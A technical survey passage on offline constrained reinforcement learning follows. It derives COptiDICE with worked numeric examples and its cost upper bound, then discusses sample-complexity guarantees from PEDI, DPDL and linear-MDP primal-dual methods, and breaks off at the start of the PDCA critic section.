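Σ_{a′} d(s′, a′) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a)

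Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the share of time spent in s′, and the right side adds up the share from starting there and the share from arriving there. COptiDICE solves

maximize over d ≥ 0: Σ d · r − α · E_{μ_D}[ f(d/μ_D) ]

subject to the flow constraints and Σ d · c ≤ τ.

Without the term in α, this is the standard linear program for a CMDP. The α term is an f-divergence that penalizes distance from the data distribution, where f is strictly convex with f(1) = 0 and α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, the penalty equals (α/2) · (E_{μ_D}[w²] − 1), because density ratios average to one over the data. Since E_{μ_D}[w²] is the squared ℓ2 coverage coefficient, the penalty discourages the distribution mismatch that magnifies errors in a cost estimate.

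The program still contains the unknown transition probabilities P. To remove them, Lee and colleagues form the Lagrangian, with the multiplier λ for the cost limit and a multiplier ν(s) for the flow constraint at each state. Everything that multiplies d(s, a) then collects into one quantity:

e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ · E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

Since ν behaves like a state value function for the reward r − λc, e is an advantage. It measures how much better an action turns out than the value of the state predicts. Replacing d by w · μ_D turns the whole Lagrangian into averages over the data and the starting states:

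E_{μ_D}[ w·e − α·f(w) ] + (1 − γ) · E_{p₀}[ν(s₀)] + λτ

The task is to maximize this over w ≥ 0 and minimize it over λ ≥ 0 and ν. Strong duality permits doing the maximization first, and each pair (s, a) has its own w, so the maximization splits into separate one-variable problems. Setting the derivative e − α·f′(w) to zero and replacing negative solutions by zero gives

w = ( (f′)⁻¹(e/α) )₊

For the quadratic f, this is w = (1 + e/α)₊. An action with zero advantage keeps its share of the data, one with positive advantage gets a larger share, and one with e ≤ −α gets none.

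Substituting this w into the Lagrangian leaves a function L(λ, ν) to minimize. For any fixed w the Lagrangian is linear in λ and ν, so L, its maximum over w, is convex. The slope of L in λ is τ − E_{μ_D}[w·c], which is how far the cost is below its limit, and its slope in ν(s) is the imbalance in the flow at s. At the minimum the flows balance and the cost limit holds.

With λ held fixed, the problem reduces to *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) applied to the reward r − λc. That earlier method was derived the same way, but for reward alone. The fitted-Q game needed a separate regression to find each policy's cost. Here E_{μ_D}[w·c] gives the cost directly, and one objective replaces the separate ones for policy, critics and multiplier. The problem is convex in the values of ν, but when a neural network represents ν, as in the paper's continuous tasks, it is no longer convex in the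 network's weights.

### Why unlogged actions never enter

The target in fitted Q iteration maximizes over all actions at s′, while the target in an actor-critic method uses an action from the current policy. Either can select an action that is not in the log. In COptiDICE, the corresponding term is ν(s′), which depends only on the next state. The method still compares actions, but through w, which exists only for logged state-action pairs. Because the training objective does not use the values of unlogged actions, the method cannot overestimate them.

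Lee, Jeon and colleagues illustrated the difference with an example that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The values learned by an ordinary actor-critic method diverged outside the range of logged actions, and the policy shifted toward actions in that region. AlgaeDICE, an older method, did no better when its penalty was small. It starts from the same penalized objective as OptiDICE but imposes the flow constraint on state-action pairs, so it has to sample an action from the current policy at s′. OptiDICE put all its weight on logged actions. On D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning without cost limits, OptiDICE beat the best of eight earlier methods in 7 of 15 tasks.

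### The one-state example

The example has A and B at 50% of the log each, with rewards 0.3 and 0.9 and costs 0 and 1, and a cost limit of 0.2. Take the quadratic f and α = 0.1. With γ = 0 the flow constraint says only that the ratios average to one:

0.5 · w_A + 0.5 · w_B = 1

The cost limit is binding, so 0.5 · w_B = 0.2. This gives w_B = 0.4 and w_A = 1.6. The multipliers follow from w = 1 + e/α. For A, 1.6 = 1 + (0.3 − ν)/0.1, so ν = 0.24. For B, 0.4 = 1 + (0.9 − λ − 0.24)/0.1, so λ = 0.72.

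| Action | Share of the data | Advantage e | Ratio w | Share in the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.06 | 1.6 | 80% |
| B | 50% | −0.06 | 0.4 | 20% |
| C | 0% | never computed | none | 0% |

The learned policy is optimal, with a reward of 0.42 and a cost of exactly 0.2. C has no row in the log, so it gets no ratio and no share, and its misleading fitted values never arise. A single stochastic policy is also enough here, whereas the fitted-Q game needed a mixture over rounds.

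Without C, the fitted-Q game would settle at λ = 0.6. Here λ is higher because the penalty pulls the policy back toward the log's even split, which has a cost of 0.5, and λ must offset that pull too. For general α, λ = 0.6 + 1.2α. The ratios do not change with α in this example because two equations already determine them.

In other problems, the penalty lowers the reward. If the limit were 0.7 and α = 1, the solution would be w_A = 0.7 and w_B = 1.3. Its cost would be 0.65 and its reward 0.69, although the limit allows a reward of 0.72.

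### What the assumption of positive data hides

The derivation assumes that μ_D is positive for every state-action pair. The example violates this assumption, but the method still works. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that, without the assumption, the same formulas solve a smaller CMDP, which contains only the logged states and actions and uses the transition frequencies observed in the log. They consider this a sensible goal because restricting the policy to the data prevents unexpected failures.

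The optimum of the smaller problem can be much worse than that of the real one. If C actually had a reward of 0.9 and no cost, COptiDICE would still return the policy worth 0.42, because it ignores actions nobody has tried. Any cautious method has a similar drawback.

The smaller problem may also have no solution. If the log contained only B, the flow constraint would force w_B = 1 and a cost of 1, five times the limit. In the dual problem, the best choice of ν for a given λ is 0.9 − λ, which makes L equal to 0.9 − 0.8λ. L keeps falling as λ rises, so the multiplier grows without bound while the policy continues to play B. Slater's condition may therefore fail for the logged problem even though it holds for the real one, where always playing A is safe.

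The assumption leaves out even more in continuous problems. Almost every logged state occurs once, with one action, so an exact table would offer almost no choice of action. Any improvement on the logged behavior has to come from the ν and policy networks generalizing across nearby states. The method still never evaluates an unlogged action, but the ν network can be wrong about states that appear in the log with no action taken from them, such as the last state of a truncated trajectory.

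### An upper bound on the cost

The version described so far, which Lee and colleagues call naive, adjusts λ using the estimated cost E_{μ_D}[w·c], which has errors because the log is finite. Errors in the reward may do little harm as long as the better actions still rank higher, but errors in the cost can change whether a policy appears to meet the fixed limit. The optimization also tends to select ratios whose cost is underestimated, and it lets the estimated cost rise to the limit, so the true cost can exceed it.

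The full version of COptiDICE therefore makes λ respond to an upper bound. It holds the current w fixed and imagines an adversary who reweights the logged samples to make the cost look as high as possible. A sample x consists of a starting state s₀ and a logged transition (s, a, s′). The adversary picks a distribution p̃ over samples to

maximize E_{p̃}[ w(s, a) · c(s, a) ]

subject to KL( p̃ ‖ μ_D ) ≤ ε and the flow constraint with p̃ · w in place of d.

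The first constraint keeps the reweighted data close to the real data. The second requires the reweighted visits to balance at every state, with starting and transition probabilities also taken from p̃. At ε = 0 the adversary can't change anything, so the bound equals the naive estimate. A larger ε gives a higher estimate and a more cautious policy.

Lee and colleagues reduce this problem to a minimization over a number κ ≥ 0, the multiplier for the KL limit, and a function χ(s), which holds the multipliers for the flow:

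κ · log E_{μ_D}[ exp( g(x)/κ ) ] + κε

where g(x) = w(s, a) · (c(s, a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀).

The worst-case weight of a sample is proportional to exp(g(x)/κ), so samples that contribute more to the cost get larger weights. Like the objective for ν, this objective uses only logged samples, and χ takes only a state as input.

With the bound, the method loses part of its original appeal, the proof that one convex minimization solves the whole problem. Training now alternates between minimizing L over ν, minimizing the bound over κ and χ, and adjusting λ by the difference between the limit and the bound. These updates have different objectives, so the proof applies only to the naive version.

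In the one-state example the adversary has no room at all. The flow constraint is E_{p̃}[w] = 1, or

1.6 · p̃(A) + 0.4 · p̃(B) = 1,

and the two probabilities must also sum to one. The only solution is p̃(A) = p̃(B) = 0.5, the original data. The formula confirms this. With χ = −1/3, g equals 0.2 for both actions, and the bound is 0.2 + κε, which falls to 0.2 as κ goes to zero. So the full version returns the same policy as the naive one for every ε. No pessimism is needed here, because the cost of each logged action is known exactly.

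A third logged action would give the adversary some freedom to change the data distribution. Suppose the log contains A, B and a new action D equally often, D has reward 0.6 and cost 0.5, and the limit is 0.3. The naive solution keeps λ = 0.72 and ν = 0.24, with ratios of 1.6, 0.4 and 1 for A, B and D. The two equations then require only that p̃(A) = p̃(B), so the adversary can raise D's share of the data from a third to 40%. This increases the estimated cost from 0.30 to 0.32, at a KL divergence of about 0.01.

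Yet this pessimism has no basis, because the policy plays D a third of the time regardless of the log, and its true cost is exactly 0.30. The adversary has changed the policy's behavior along with the data. Noisy costs and random transitions are better reasons for caution. For instance, if B's rows showed different costs, the adversary could put more weight on the rows with higher costs without changing B's total share, which would reflect real uncertainty about B's cost.

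### Why the bound is not a confidence interval

The bound adapts one from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which computes a confidence interval for the value of a given policy. *CoinDICE* also lets an adversary reweight the data within a small divergence, but it solves for the density ratio again under each reweighting, so the ratio always corresponds to the given policy. In the example with D, the ratio of D would fall as D's share of the data rose, and the estimated cost would stay at 0.30.

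Dai and colleagues prove that, with an allowed divergence of ξ/n, the interval contains the true value with a probability that approaches 1 − δ as the number of samples n grows. Here ξ is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom, which is about 3.84 for 95% confidence. The proof assumes independent samples and a unique solution to the optimization problem. A second theorem covers finite samples, but it requires a larger ξ, which grows with log n and the complexity of the function classes. Dai and colleagues found the second result conservative and used the asymptotic version in their experiments.

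COptiDICE fixes w to avoid the extra maximization over ratios, so the bound takes much less computation. Unlike CoinDICE, it also doesn't need to sample the policy's own actions at s′, which may be missing from the log. However, the theorem no longer applies to the bound. With w fixed, the reweighted visits p̃ · w need not match the learned policy, so the bound can be too high, as it was with D. It can also be too low, because fixing w rules out some reweightings that CoinDICE allows.

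Using the interval during training raises a further problem. CoinDICE's theorem applies to a policy fixed in advance, but COptiDICE selects w on the same data that it uses to compute the bound. A policy chosen for its low estimated cost is more likely than an arbitrary one to have a true cost above the estimate.

Lee and colleagues set ε by hand, using 0.1/N in their tabular experiments, where N is the number of trajectories. If N counts as the sample size in CoinDICE's formula, then ξ = 0.1, which corresponds to a confidence level of only about 25%. If each of up to 50 steps per trajectory counts as an independent sample instead, ξ can be as high as 5 and the level about 97%. Steps within a trajectory are not independent, so the actual level is presumably somewhere between the two, but the theorem would still not apply to a fixed w.

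The paper proves no finite-sample safety result. Its two propositions derive the closed form for w and reduce the adversary's problem, but neither bounds how far the true cost can exceed the estimate. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists COptiDICE as needing only partial coverage but enters "None" for its sample complexity. Partial coverage is a fair description of the design, since only the returned policy's ratio has to be finite, but no theorem establishes how much data would then be enough. *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, 2022) claimed the first algorithm with non-asymptotic confidence bounds on a policy's true cost.

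### From ratios to a policy

A density ratio weights logged rows, but it doesn't directly choose an action in a new state. In a small finite problem, policy extraction takes one line:

π(a | s) = w(s, a) · μ_D(s, a) / Σ_{a′} w(s, a′) · μ_D(s, a′)

In continuous problems the sum becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so COptiDICE uses weighted behavior cloning. It trains a policy network to

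maximize E_{μ_D}[ w(s, a) · log π(a | s) ].

This is ordinary imitation of the log, except that each row counts w times. In the one-state example, rows of A count 1.6 times and rows of B 0.4 times, so the imitator plays A 80% of the time.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues had rejected weighted cloning for OptiDICE a year earlier, reporting that it worked poorly in practice. If the best policy differs a lot from the logging policy, few rows have a positive weight, so the imitator has little to learn from. The OptiDICE team instead trained the policy to match the target policy on all logged states, which required a model of the logging policy and estimates of w for actions sampled from the new policy. Those estimates are extrapolations whenever the sampled action is not in the log. Weighted cloning uses data less efficiently, but it keeps unlogged actions out of the extraction step too.

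The final policy can still choose actions that are absent from the data, because a network that outputs a smooth distribution gives some probability to actions between the logged ones. If the good rows show a car passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, a single bell curve fitted to both would be centered on the obstacle. COptiDICE's policy network reduces this risk by outputting a mixture of five bell curves. *AlberDICE* (2023) describes the same failure for teams of agents, where cloning each agent's policy separately can produce combinations of actions that never occur in the data.

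Another weakness is that w can be zero for every logged action in a state. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the policy is then undefined in that state and weighted cloning ignores that state's data. This is harmless as long as the policy stays in the states covered by the optimized distribution, but after a disturbance it may have to act in a state from which it has learned nothing.

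### The bias from a single next state

The advantage e(s, a) contains an average over next states, but each logged row contains only one next state. In large problems, COptiDICE replaces the average with the single observed value ν(s′) and computes w from the resulting estimate ê. Lee, Jeon and colleagues proved that, because L is convex in e, the expected training objective is an upper bound on L by Jensen's inequality, and that the two are equal when transitions are deterministic.

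Minimizing an upper bound can make the policy optimistic about actions with random outcomes. For example, with the quadratic f and α = 0.1, an action whose true advantage is 0 should have a ratio of 1. Suppose it leads with equal probability to a good state, where ê = 0.2, or a bad one, where ê = −0.2. The rows with the good outcome get w = 1 + 2 = 3, and those with the bad outcome get 1 − 2 = −1, which is clipped to 0. The action's average weight is therefore 1.5, so weighted cloning chooses it too often compared with an equally good action whose outcome is predictable.

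The estimated flow is also wrong. It counts only the action's transitions into the good state, as though the policy could choose the outcome. If accidents happen in the bad state, their costs are left out of E_{μ_D}[w·c]. The upper bound does not correct this, because it starts from the same weights. The bias is therefore most dangerous when an action is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. It cannot appear in the paper's continuous tasks, because their physics simulator is deterministic.

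The upper bound on cost also has a smaller bias. Its formula takes the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset, which COptiDICE approximates using batches of 1,024 rows. The logarithm of a batch average is too low on average, so the bound is slightly less cautious than intended. Lee and colleagues say that the approximation worked well with batches of this size.

### Random CMDPs

The first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs with 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Each action led to one of four random next states. A single hard-to-reach state gave a reward of 1. One action had zero cost in every state, so a safe policy always existed. The other actions had random costs, mostly close to 0 or 1. The cost limit was 0.1.

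For each CMDP, Lee and colleagues built a logging policy whose reward was 90% of the way from that of a uniformly random policy to that of the optimal one. The policy's cost was either 0.09, just under the limit, or 0.11, just over it. They sampled between 10 and 2,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps. They compared both versions of COptiDICE with plain imitation, a model-based method and C-SPIBB. The model-based method estimates the transition probabilities and solves the resulting CMDP as if the estimates were exact. C-SPIBB is a constrained variant of an offline method that stays near the logging policy where data are scarce.

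When the data contained few trajectories from the safe logging policy, the model-based method far exceeded the cost limit and earned less reward than the logging policy. It exploited errors in its model, much as the fitted-Q game exploits errors in its critics. C-SPIBB and the naive version of COptiDICE improved on the logging policy more reliably and violated the limit less. The full version of COptiDICE satisfied the limit much more strictly and still earned more reward than the model-based method and C-SPIBB.

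The two versions of COptiDICE differed more clearly when the logging policy had a cost of 0.11, just above the limit of 0.1. Only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit, and it gave up some reward on the smallest datasets to do so. Staying near the data, which had helped when the data were safe, now pulled the policy toward violations. The naive version enforces the limit on its estimate of the cost, so that estimate probably ended up at exactly 0.1, where any underestimate means the true cost exceeds the limit.

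These results are averages over the 10,000 runs, so many individual policies could have a cost above 0.1 even when the average is below it. The experiment supports the claim that the upper bound lowers the average cost, but it doesn't show how often the bound fails, which matters to someone who deploys one policy from one dataset.

The appendices vary the limit from 0.08 to 0.12 on the same data. The other methods' performance fell most at the strict end of this range, while the full version stayed robust. The appendices also mix trajectories from the safe and unsafe policies in proportions of 80 to 20 and 20 to 80. In each case, the results followed the same pattern as those for the policy that supplied most of the data.

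A further test removed actions from the log, which the assumption μ_D > 0 rules out. When the logging policy used only the free action, no method could improve on it, because the log contained only one action in each state. With two or three of the four actions in the log, the offline methods found better policies, and COptiDICE again had the best balance between reward and cost. At least for small finite problems, this supports the appendix's argument that the method works on the logged part of the problem.

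### The Real-World RL tasks

For continuous control, Lee and colleagues used four tasks from the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control problems with added difficulties such as safety constraints. In one task, the policy swings up a pole on a cart. In the other three, it makes a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. Each step that breaks the task's safety rule, for example by moving a joint too fast, has a cost of 1. The average cost had to stay below 0.1 for the cart and the walker and below 0.3 for the four-legged robot and the humanoid.

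The data came from policies saved during the training of online agents with various cost limits. Each dataset had 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, and in the main ones 80% of the trajectories were safe. The safe trajectories tended to have low reward. For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran plain imitation, an offline method without constraints called CRR, and a version of CRR with a cost critic and a multiplier.

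Imitation generally stayed within the limit but earned little, while CRR earned far more but didn't reliably stay within the limit. The naive version of COptiDICE often broke the limit even with mostly safe data. The version with the upper bound was more robust than the other methods and earned much more than imitation. A larger ε made it more cautious, as intended.

On the walker task, Lee and colleagues also lowered the share of safe trajectories to 50% and 20%. Reward and cost rose together for all methods. With mostly unsafe data, the naive version violated the constraint severely, while the full version avoided violations more consistently. This matches the result from the random CMDPs with the unsafe logging policy. The two experiments are good evidence for using the upper bound instead of the naive estimate.

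The case against other methods is weaker. The constrained version of CRR may have performed poorly partly because it adjusts its multiplier using the average learned cost of logged actions in logged states, rather than the cost of the new policy from its starting states. The comparison omitted CPQ, which Lee and colleagues describe as concurrent work, and the fitted-Q game, which they excluded as limited to discrete actions.

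Lee and colleagues used only five runs per task and tuned α separately for each. They don't explain how to choose α or ε from the log alone, and ε determines how much protection the upper bound gives. On a later shared benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that COptiDICE's average cost exceeded the limit in all three groups of tasks.

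## 2021 to 2024: guarantees under partial coverage for tabular and linear problems

Neither CPQ nor COptiDICE has a theorem on how much data is needed for the learned policy's true cost to be safe. Such theorems exist for tabular and linear problems, where one can calculate how uncertain each estimate is. In tabular problems, one can count how often each action occurs in each state, and in linear problems, a known list of features determines rewards, costs and transitions.

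### Penalized estimates

*Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced pessimistic dual iteration (PEDI). PEDI uses a Lagrangian game like that of Le and colleagues, but plans with deliberately low reward estimates and high cost estimates. Episodes last H steps, and returns are undiscounted, unnormalized sums. Wu and colleagues write every objective as a cost and allow more general constraints than a CMDP does, but the formulas below are for one reward and one cost, both between 0 and 1 at each step.

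PEDI first estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the log. It also needs an uncertainty quantifier, which is a set of error bars that all hold at once with high probability:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ Γ_P(s, a, s′), |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ Γ_r(s, a), |ĉ(s, a) − c(s, a)| ≤ Γ_c(s, a).

No return exceeds H, so errors in the transition probabilities can change a value by at most Γ(s, a) = H · Σ_{s′} Γ_P(s, a, s′). The penalties enter when PEDI plans backward from the last step:

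Q_r = r̂ + P̂V_r − Γ − Γ_r

Q_c = ĉ + P̂V_c + Γ + Γ_c

Here V_r and V_c are the penalized values at the next step, and P̂ averages them over the estimated next states. PEDI clips both results to the possible range and picks the action with the highest Q_r − λQ_c. It then adjusts λ using the penalized cost and plans again. The output is a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds.

For linear problems, the error bars for reward and cost have the form

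κ · √( x(s, a)ᵀ A⁻¹ x(s, a) ), with A = I + Σ x(s_k, a_k) x(s_k, a_k)ᵀ,

where x(s, a) is the feature vector, the sum runs over the logged rows for that step, and κ grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. The error bar is then κ/√(n + 1) for a pair with n rows.

### A rarely logged action

A variant of the one-state example shows what such a penalty does. A new action E replaces C, while A, B and the cost limit of 0.2 stay the same. E has an average reward of 0.6 and causes an accident, with a cost of 1, in 30% of uses. By luck, only four of the 25 rows of E in the log show an accident. The probability of four or fewer is about 9%.

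If the penalty is 2/√n, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that all six error bars simultaneously contain the true values with probability at least 99.6%.

| Action | Rows | Penalty | Average reward | Penalized reward | Average cost | Penalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 (clipped) |
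| E | 25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Without the penalty, E looks both safe and high-reward. The policy with the best estimated performance plays E 95% of the time and B 5%, which gives a true cost of 0.33. With the penalty, the best policy plays A 82% of the time and B 18%, which gives a true reward of 0.41 and a true cost of 0.18.

This caution gives up some reward. The true optimal policy plays E two thirds of the time and A one third, for a reward of 0.5. But its density ratio on E is about 534, so the log barely covers that policy. If the averages were accurate, E would need about 470 rows before the solution to the penalized problem played it at all.

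### Why PEDI can pass through uncovered policies

Unlike the fitted-Q game, PEDI does not need accurate cost estimates for its intermediate policies. Any errors only have to be in the safe direction. Write R̃(π) and C̃(π) for a policy's penalized reward and cost, and U(π) for the penalties it is expected to collect along its path. When the error bars hold, R̃(π) is never above the true reward and C̃(π) is never below the true cost, and each is off by at most 2U(π). In each round the planner's choice π_k scores at least as well as the optimal policy π*, so in outline

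R̃(π_k) − λC̃(π_k) ≥ R̃(π*) − λC̃(π*) ≥ J_r(π*) − λJ_c(π*) − 2(1 + λ)U(π*).

The right-hand side does not include the penalties along π_k's own path. If π_k visits states that the data cover poorly, its penalized cost goes up, λ rises and later policies avoid those states. The same argument works with any other safe policy in place of π*, so PEDI's guarantee also holds relative to the best safe policy that the data cover well.

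After K rounds, the bounds on the returned mixture are

reward shortfall ≤ ε_K + U_D

cost above the limit ≤ (2/ρ) · (ε_K + U_D)

where ε_K shrinks as 1/√K and U_D is 2√2 · (1 + ρ) times the sum, over the H steps, of π*'s expected Γ + max(Γ_r, Γ_c). The constant ρ is at least 2 and grows as the room for strictly safe policies vanishes, much like 1/φ under Slater's condition. PEDI uses ρ as a setting, so the user has to know it.

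Wu and colleagues place only one condition on the dataset, which they call compliance. Given the logged state, the action and everything recorded earlier, the next state and the cost must follow the true probabilities. The person collecting the data may change policy along the way, but deleting the trajectories that ended in accidents would break the condition.

Wu and colleagues therefore say the method needs no coverage assumption. This is correct, but if the log omits the actions of π*, U_D is so large that the bound gives no useful comparison between the learned policy and π*. If the density ratio of π* against each logging policy is at most ς at every step, U_D shrinks in proportion to ς/√N, where N is the number of trajectories. A lower bound in the same paper shows that, in the worst case, every algorithm incurs a reward loss of this form, up to factors such as the horizon and the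 number of features.

### Capping the density ratio

PEDI's data requirement grows with ς², so halving the error when ς doubles takes 16 times as much data. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) reduced the growth in ς to linear for tabular problems. The paper omits the factor (1 − γ) from its returns, but the rates below are for normalized returns. Its constraints require a utility return of at least zero, which is equivalent to the cost limit when the utility is set to τ − c.

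Their method, deviation-controlled primal-dual learning (DPDL), starts from the same linear program as COptiDICE. COptiDICE penalizes distance from the data, while DPDL sets hard caps on the density ratio w:

w(s, a) ≤ ψ for every pair, and Σ w(s, a) ≤ 𝒩ψ, with 𝒩 = min(|S| + I, |S||A|).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and I is the number of constraints. Under the first cap, the policy can visit a pair at most ψ times as often as the log does. With ψ = 10, it could play E at most 1.2% of the time, and it could never play an action missing from the log. The cap on the sum uses a fact about linear programs, which is that some optimal policy uses at most |S| + I state-action pairs. The coverage coefficient C* is the smallest ψ for which an optimal policy meets both caps.

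DPDL never estimates the transition probabilities. Each iteration draws one logged row and takes a small step on the state values ν, the multiplier λ and the ratio for that row's state-action pair. The ratio rises when COptiDICE's advantage for that single row, r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s), is positive. The gradient printed in the paper swaps s and s′, which is inconsistent with the paper's Lagrangian. DPDL then projects the ratios back under the caps. Finally, it averages the iterates and extracts a policy using estimated frequencies in place of μ_D.

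Up to logarithmic factors, DPDL needs on the order of

𝒩C* / (φ²(1 − γ)²ε²)

rows to bring the reward within order ε of the optimum and keep the true cost at or below the limit, with high probability. It achieves the exact limit by aiming for τ − 5φε, which lowers the reward by an amount of order ε. Chen and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of 𝒩C*/((1 − γ)ε²) rows, so for a fixed margin φ the gap is a factor of 1/(1 − γ). In their hard cases, the constraints force the optimal policy to spread its choices over many rarely logged actions, and the learner has to work out which of them are worth including. A further theorem shows that without Slater's condition, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation from a finite log.

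The user must know φ and an upper bound ψ on C*. If ψ is smaller than C*, both reward and constraint satisfaction can get worse. An adaptive version starts with a guess for ψ and doubles it until the result passes a safety check and the reward stops improving. This version still requires φ, and its reward guarantee is weaker if it stops before ψ reaches C*.

Chen and colleagues' proof of exact safety requires data that cover a strictly safe policy as well as an optimal one, because it assumes that a strictly safe policy exists within the caps at C*. The original one-state example, where C* = 1.6, violates this assumption. With ψ = 1.6, the policy can play A at most 80% of the time, so its cost cannot go below 0.2 and it has no safety margin. Setting ψ = 2 would allow the policy to play A every time.

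### Feature coverage in linear MDPs

In a tabular problem, data about one state-action pair give no information about the reward of another. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in d known features x(s, a), so data about one pair can inform estimates for others. Every policy's Q function is then linear in the features too, so Bellman completeness holds automatically. They normalize returns but write constraints as lower bounds.

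In such a problem, a policy's reward and cost depend only on its average feature vector m^π = E_{d^π}[x(s, a)]. Let M = E_{μ_D}[x xᵀ], and let M† be its pseudoinverse. Feature coverage requires the optimal policy's vector m* to be a combination of feature vectors in the data distribution, with

(m*)ᵀ (M†)² m* ≤ C*.

This can hold even if the optimal action is missing from the log. Suppose a low dose has features (1, 0), a high dose (0, 1) and a medium dose (0.5, 0.5), and the log contains low and high doses equally often. If the optimal policy always gives the medium dose, its density ratio is infinite. But m* = (0.5, 0.5) and M† is twice the identity matrix, so the left-hand side is only 2. The guarantee then relies on the medium dose's effects being exactly halfway between those of the other two, and the log has no medium doses with which to check this.

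Hong and Tewari's main theorem assumes a bounded density ratio, and they show that feature coverage can replace this assumption. They state the bound only for state-action pairs that the data distribution contains, but the proof also requires that the optimal policy never visit any other pair.

The algorithm looks for an average feature vector m among weighted averages of the logged ones, with each weight between −C* and C*. This makes the consequences of m easy to estimate, because each logged next state simply takes the weight of its row. Every round has four updates:

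1. A linear critic with parameters ζ looks for the largest mismatch between m and the features that the current policy would produce from the estimated flow of states.
2. The multiplier λ goes to its maximum, 1 + 1/φ, if the cost implied by m is above τ, and to zero if it is below.
3. The vector m takes a gradient step toward higher reward and lower priced cost, adjusted for the critic's values at the current and next states.
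4. The policy shifts probability toward actions that the critics so far have rated highly.

The algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the policies. λ depends on the cost of m, which the algorithm computes directly from the known cost parameters, so no step requires an accurate cost estimate for an uncovered policy. The proof uses coverage only to show that some allowed m is close to m*.

### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻²

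An earlier algorithm for linear MDPs, by Gabbianelli and others, ran a full inner loop of critic updates for every outer step, and each update used fresh data. With about 1/ε² steps in both the inner and outer loops, it needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Hong and Tewari reuse the whole dataset in every round, so more rounds take more computation but no more data.

Reusing data is only valid if the estimates are accurate for every m, critic and policy that the algorithm might reach. The difficulty is that m has one weight per row, so the number of possibilities seems to grow with the dataset. Hong and Tewari solve this by choosing at most d logged feature vectors from which all the others can be built with coefficients between −2 and 2. Every allowed m then depends on only d numbers, and the estimation error falls as 1/√n for all choices at once. Ignoring logarithms, the required number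 of rows is

n ≈ (C*)² d³ / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²)

for a reward within ε of the optimum and a cost of at most τ + ε. For ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε² is 10,000, while 1/ε⁴ is 100 million. Meeting the limit exactly requires a tighter threshold and coverage of a second policy.

Hong and Tewari claim the first computationally efficient algorithm with ε⁻² dependence under partial coverage for infinite-horizon discounted linear MDPs. They acknowledge that efficient methods had already reached this rate for finite-horizon problems. Chen and colleagues had also reached it for discounted tabular MDPs, which are linear MDPs with one feature per state-action pair. DPDL's bound is far better in the tabular case. With 50 states, four actions and one constraint, d³ is 8 million, while 𝒩 is 51.

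A large coverage coefficient can also make the linear bound useless in practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the bound vacuous for an example problem with five features and a coverage coefficient of 10,000. In Hong and Tewari's formula, (C*)²d³ would be 12.5 billion, before dividing by ε² and the other factors.

Their algorithm also requires C*, φ and the reward and cost parameters in advance. Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*, removed the need to know C* and relaxed the coverage condition to a bound on (m*)ᵀM†m*, using the empirical version of M. Their method keeps the ε⁻² rate but has no cost constraint.

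### The obstacle with neural networks

Counts are of little use in continuous problems because state-action pairs rarely repeat. The linear error bar avoids counting, but it needs fixed features in which the true functions are linear. A neural network learns its features during training and may give unlogged actions the same features as logged ones. If it gave the unlogged action C the same features as A, C would get the same small penalty as A, despite the lack of data on C.

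The penalty also grows with the number of features, d. The average of xᵀA⁻¹x over n logged rows is about d/n when n is large, and κ grows roughly as √d, so a typical penalty is about d/√n, ignoring constants. With 256 features from a network's last layer and a million rows, that is 0.26, about a quarter of the full range of a one-step reward, and PEDI adds a penalty at every step.

Methods for general function classes therefore have to incorporate pessimism without an error bar for each state-action pair. Ko and colleagues point out that combining pessimistic critics with a multiplier can then bring back the need for data that cover intermediate policies.

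## 2023: a primal-dual method with critics, and why it needs full coverage

Hong and colleagues' Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm (PDCA) builds pessimism into its critics instead of using error bars. It chooses each critic from a function class F, such as a set of neural networks, to fit the logged data while giving a low estimate of reward or a high estimate of cost. The rest of the method is a Lagrangian game like that of Le and colleagues. PDCA's critics work without Bellman completeness, but its multiplier still requires data covering every candidate policy.

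The paper omits the factor (1 − γ) from its returns. Below, J_r, J_c and τ remain normalized, while the critics f and g estimate ordinary discounted sums.

### Critics that err in a chosen direction

Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in state s. PDCA judges a candidate reward critic f by two quantities:

E(f) = max over w in W of | E_{μ_D}[ w(s, a) · ( f(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ f(s′, π) ) ] |

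A(f) = E_{μ_D}[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

E(f) is the worst weighted average of the Bellman error over the weights in a second function class, W, whose members represent density ratios. If W contains a policy's density ratio, a small E(f) guarantees a small average Bellman error over the pairs that policy visits.

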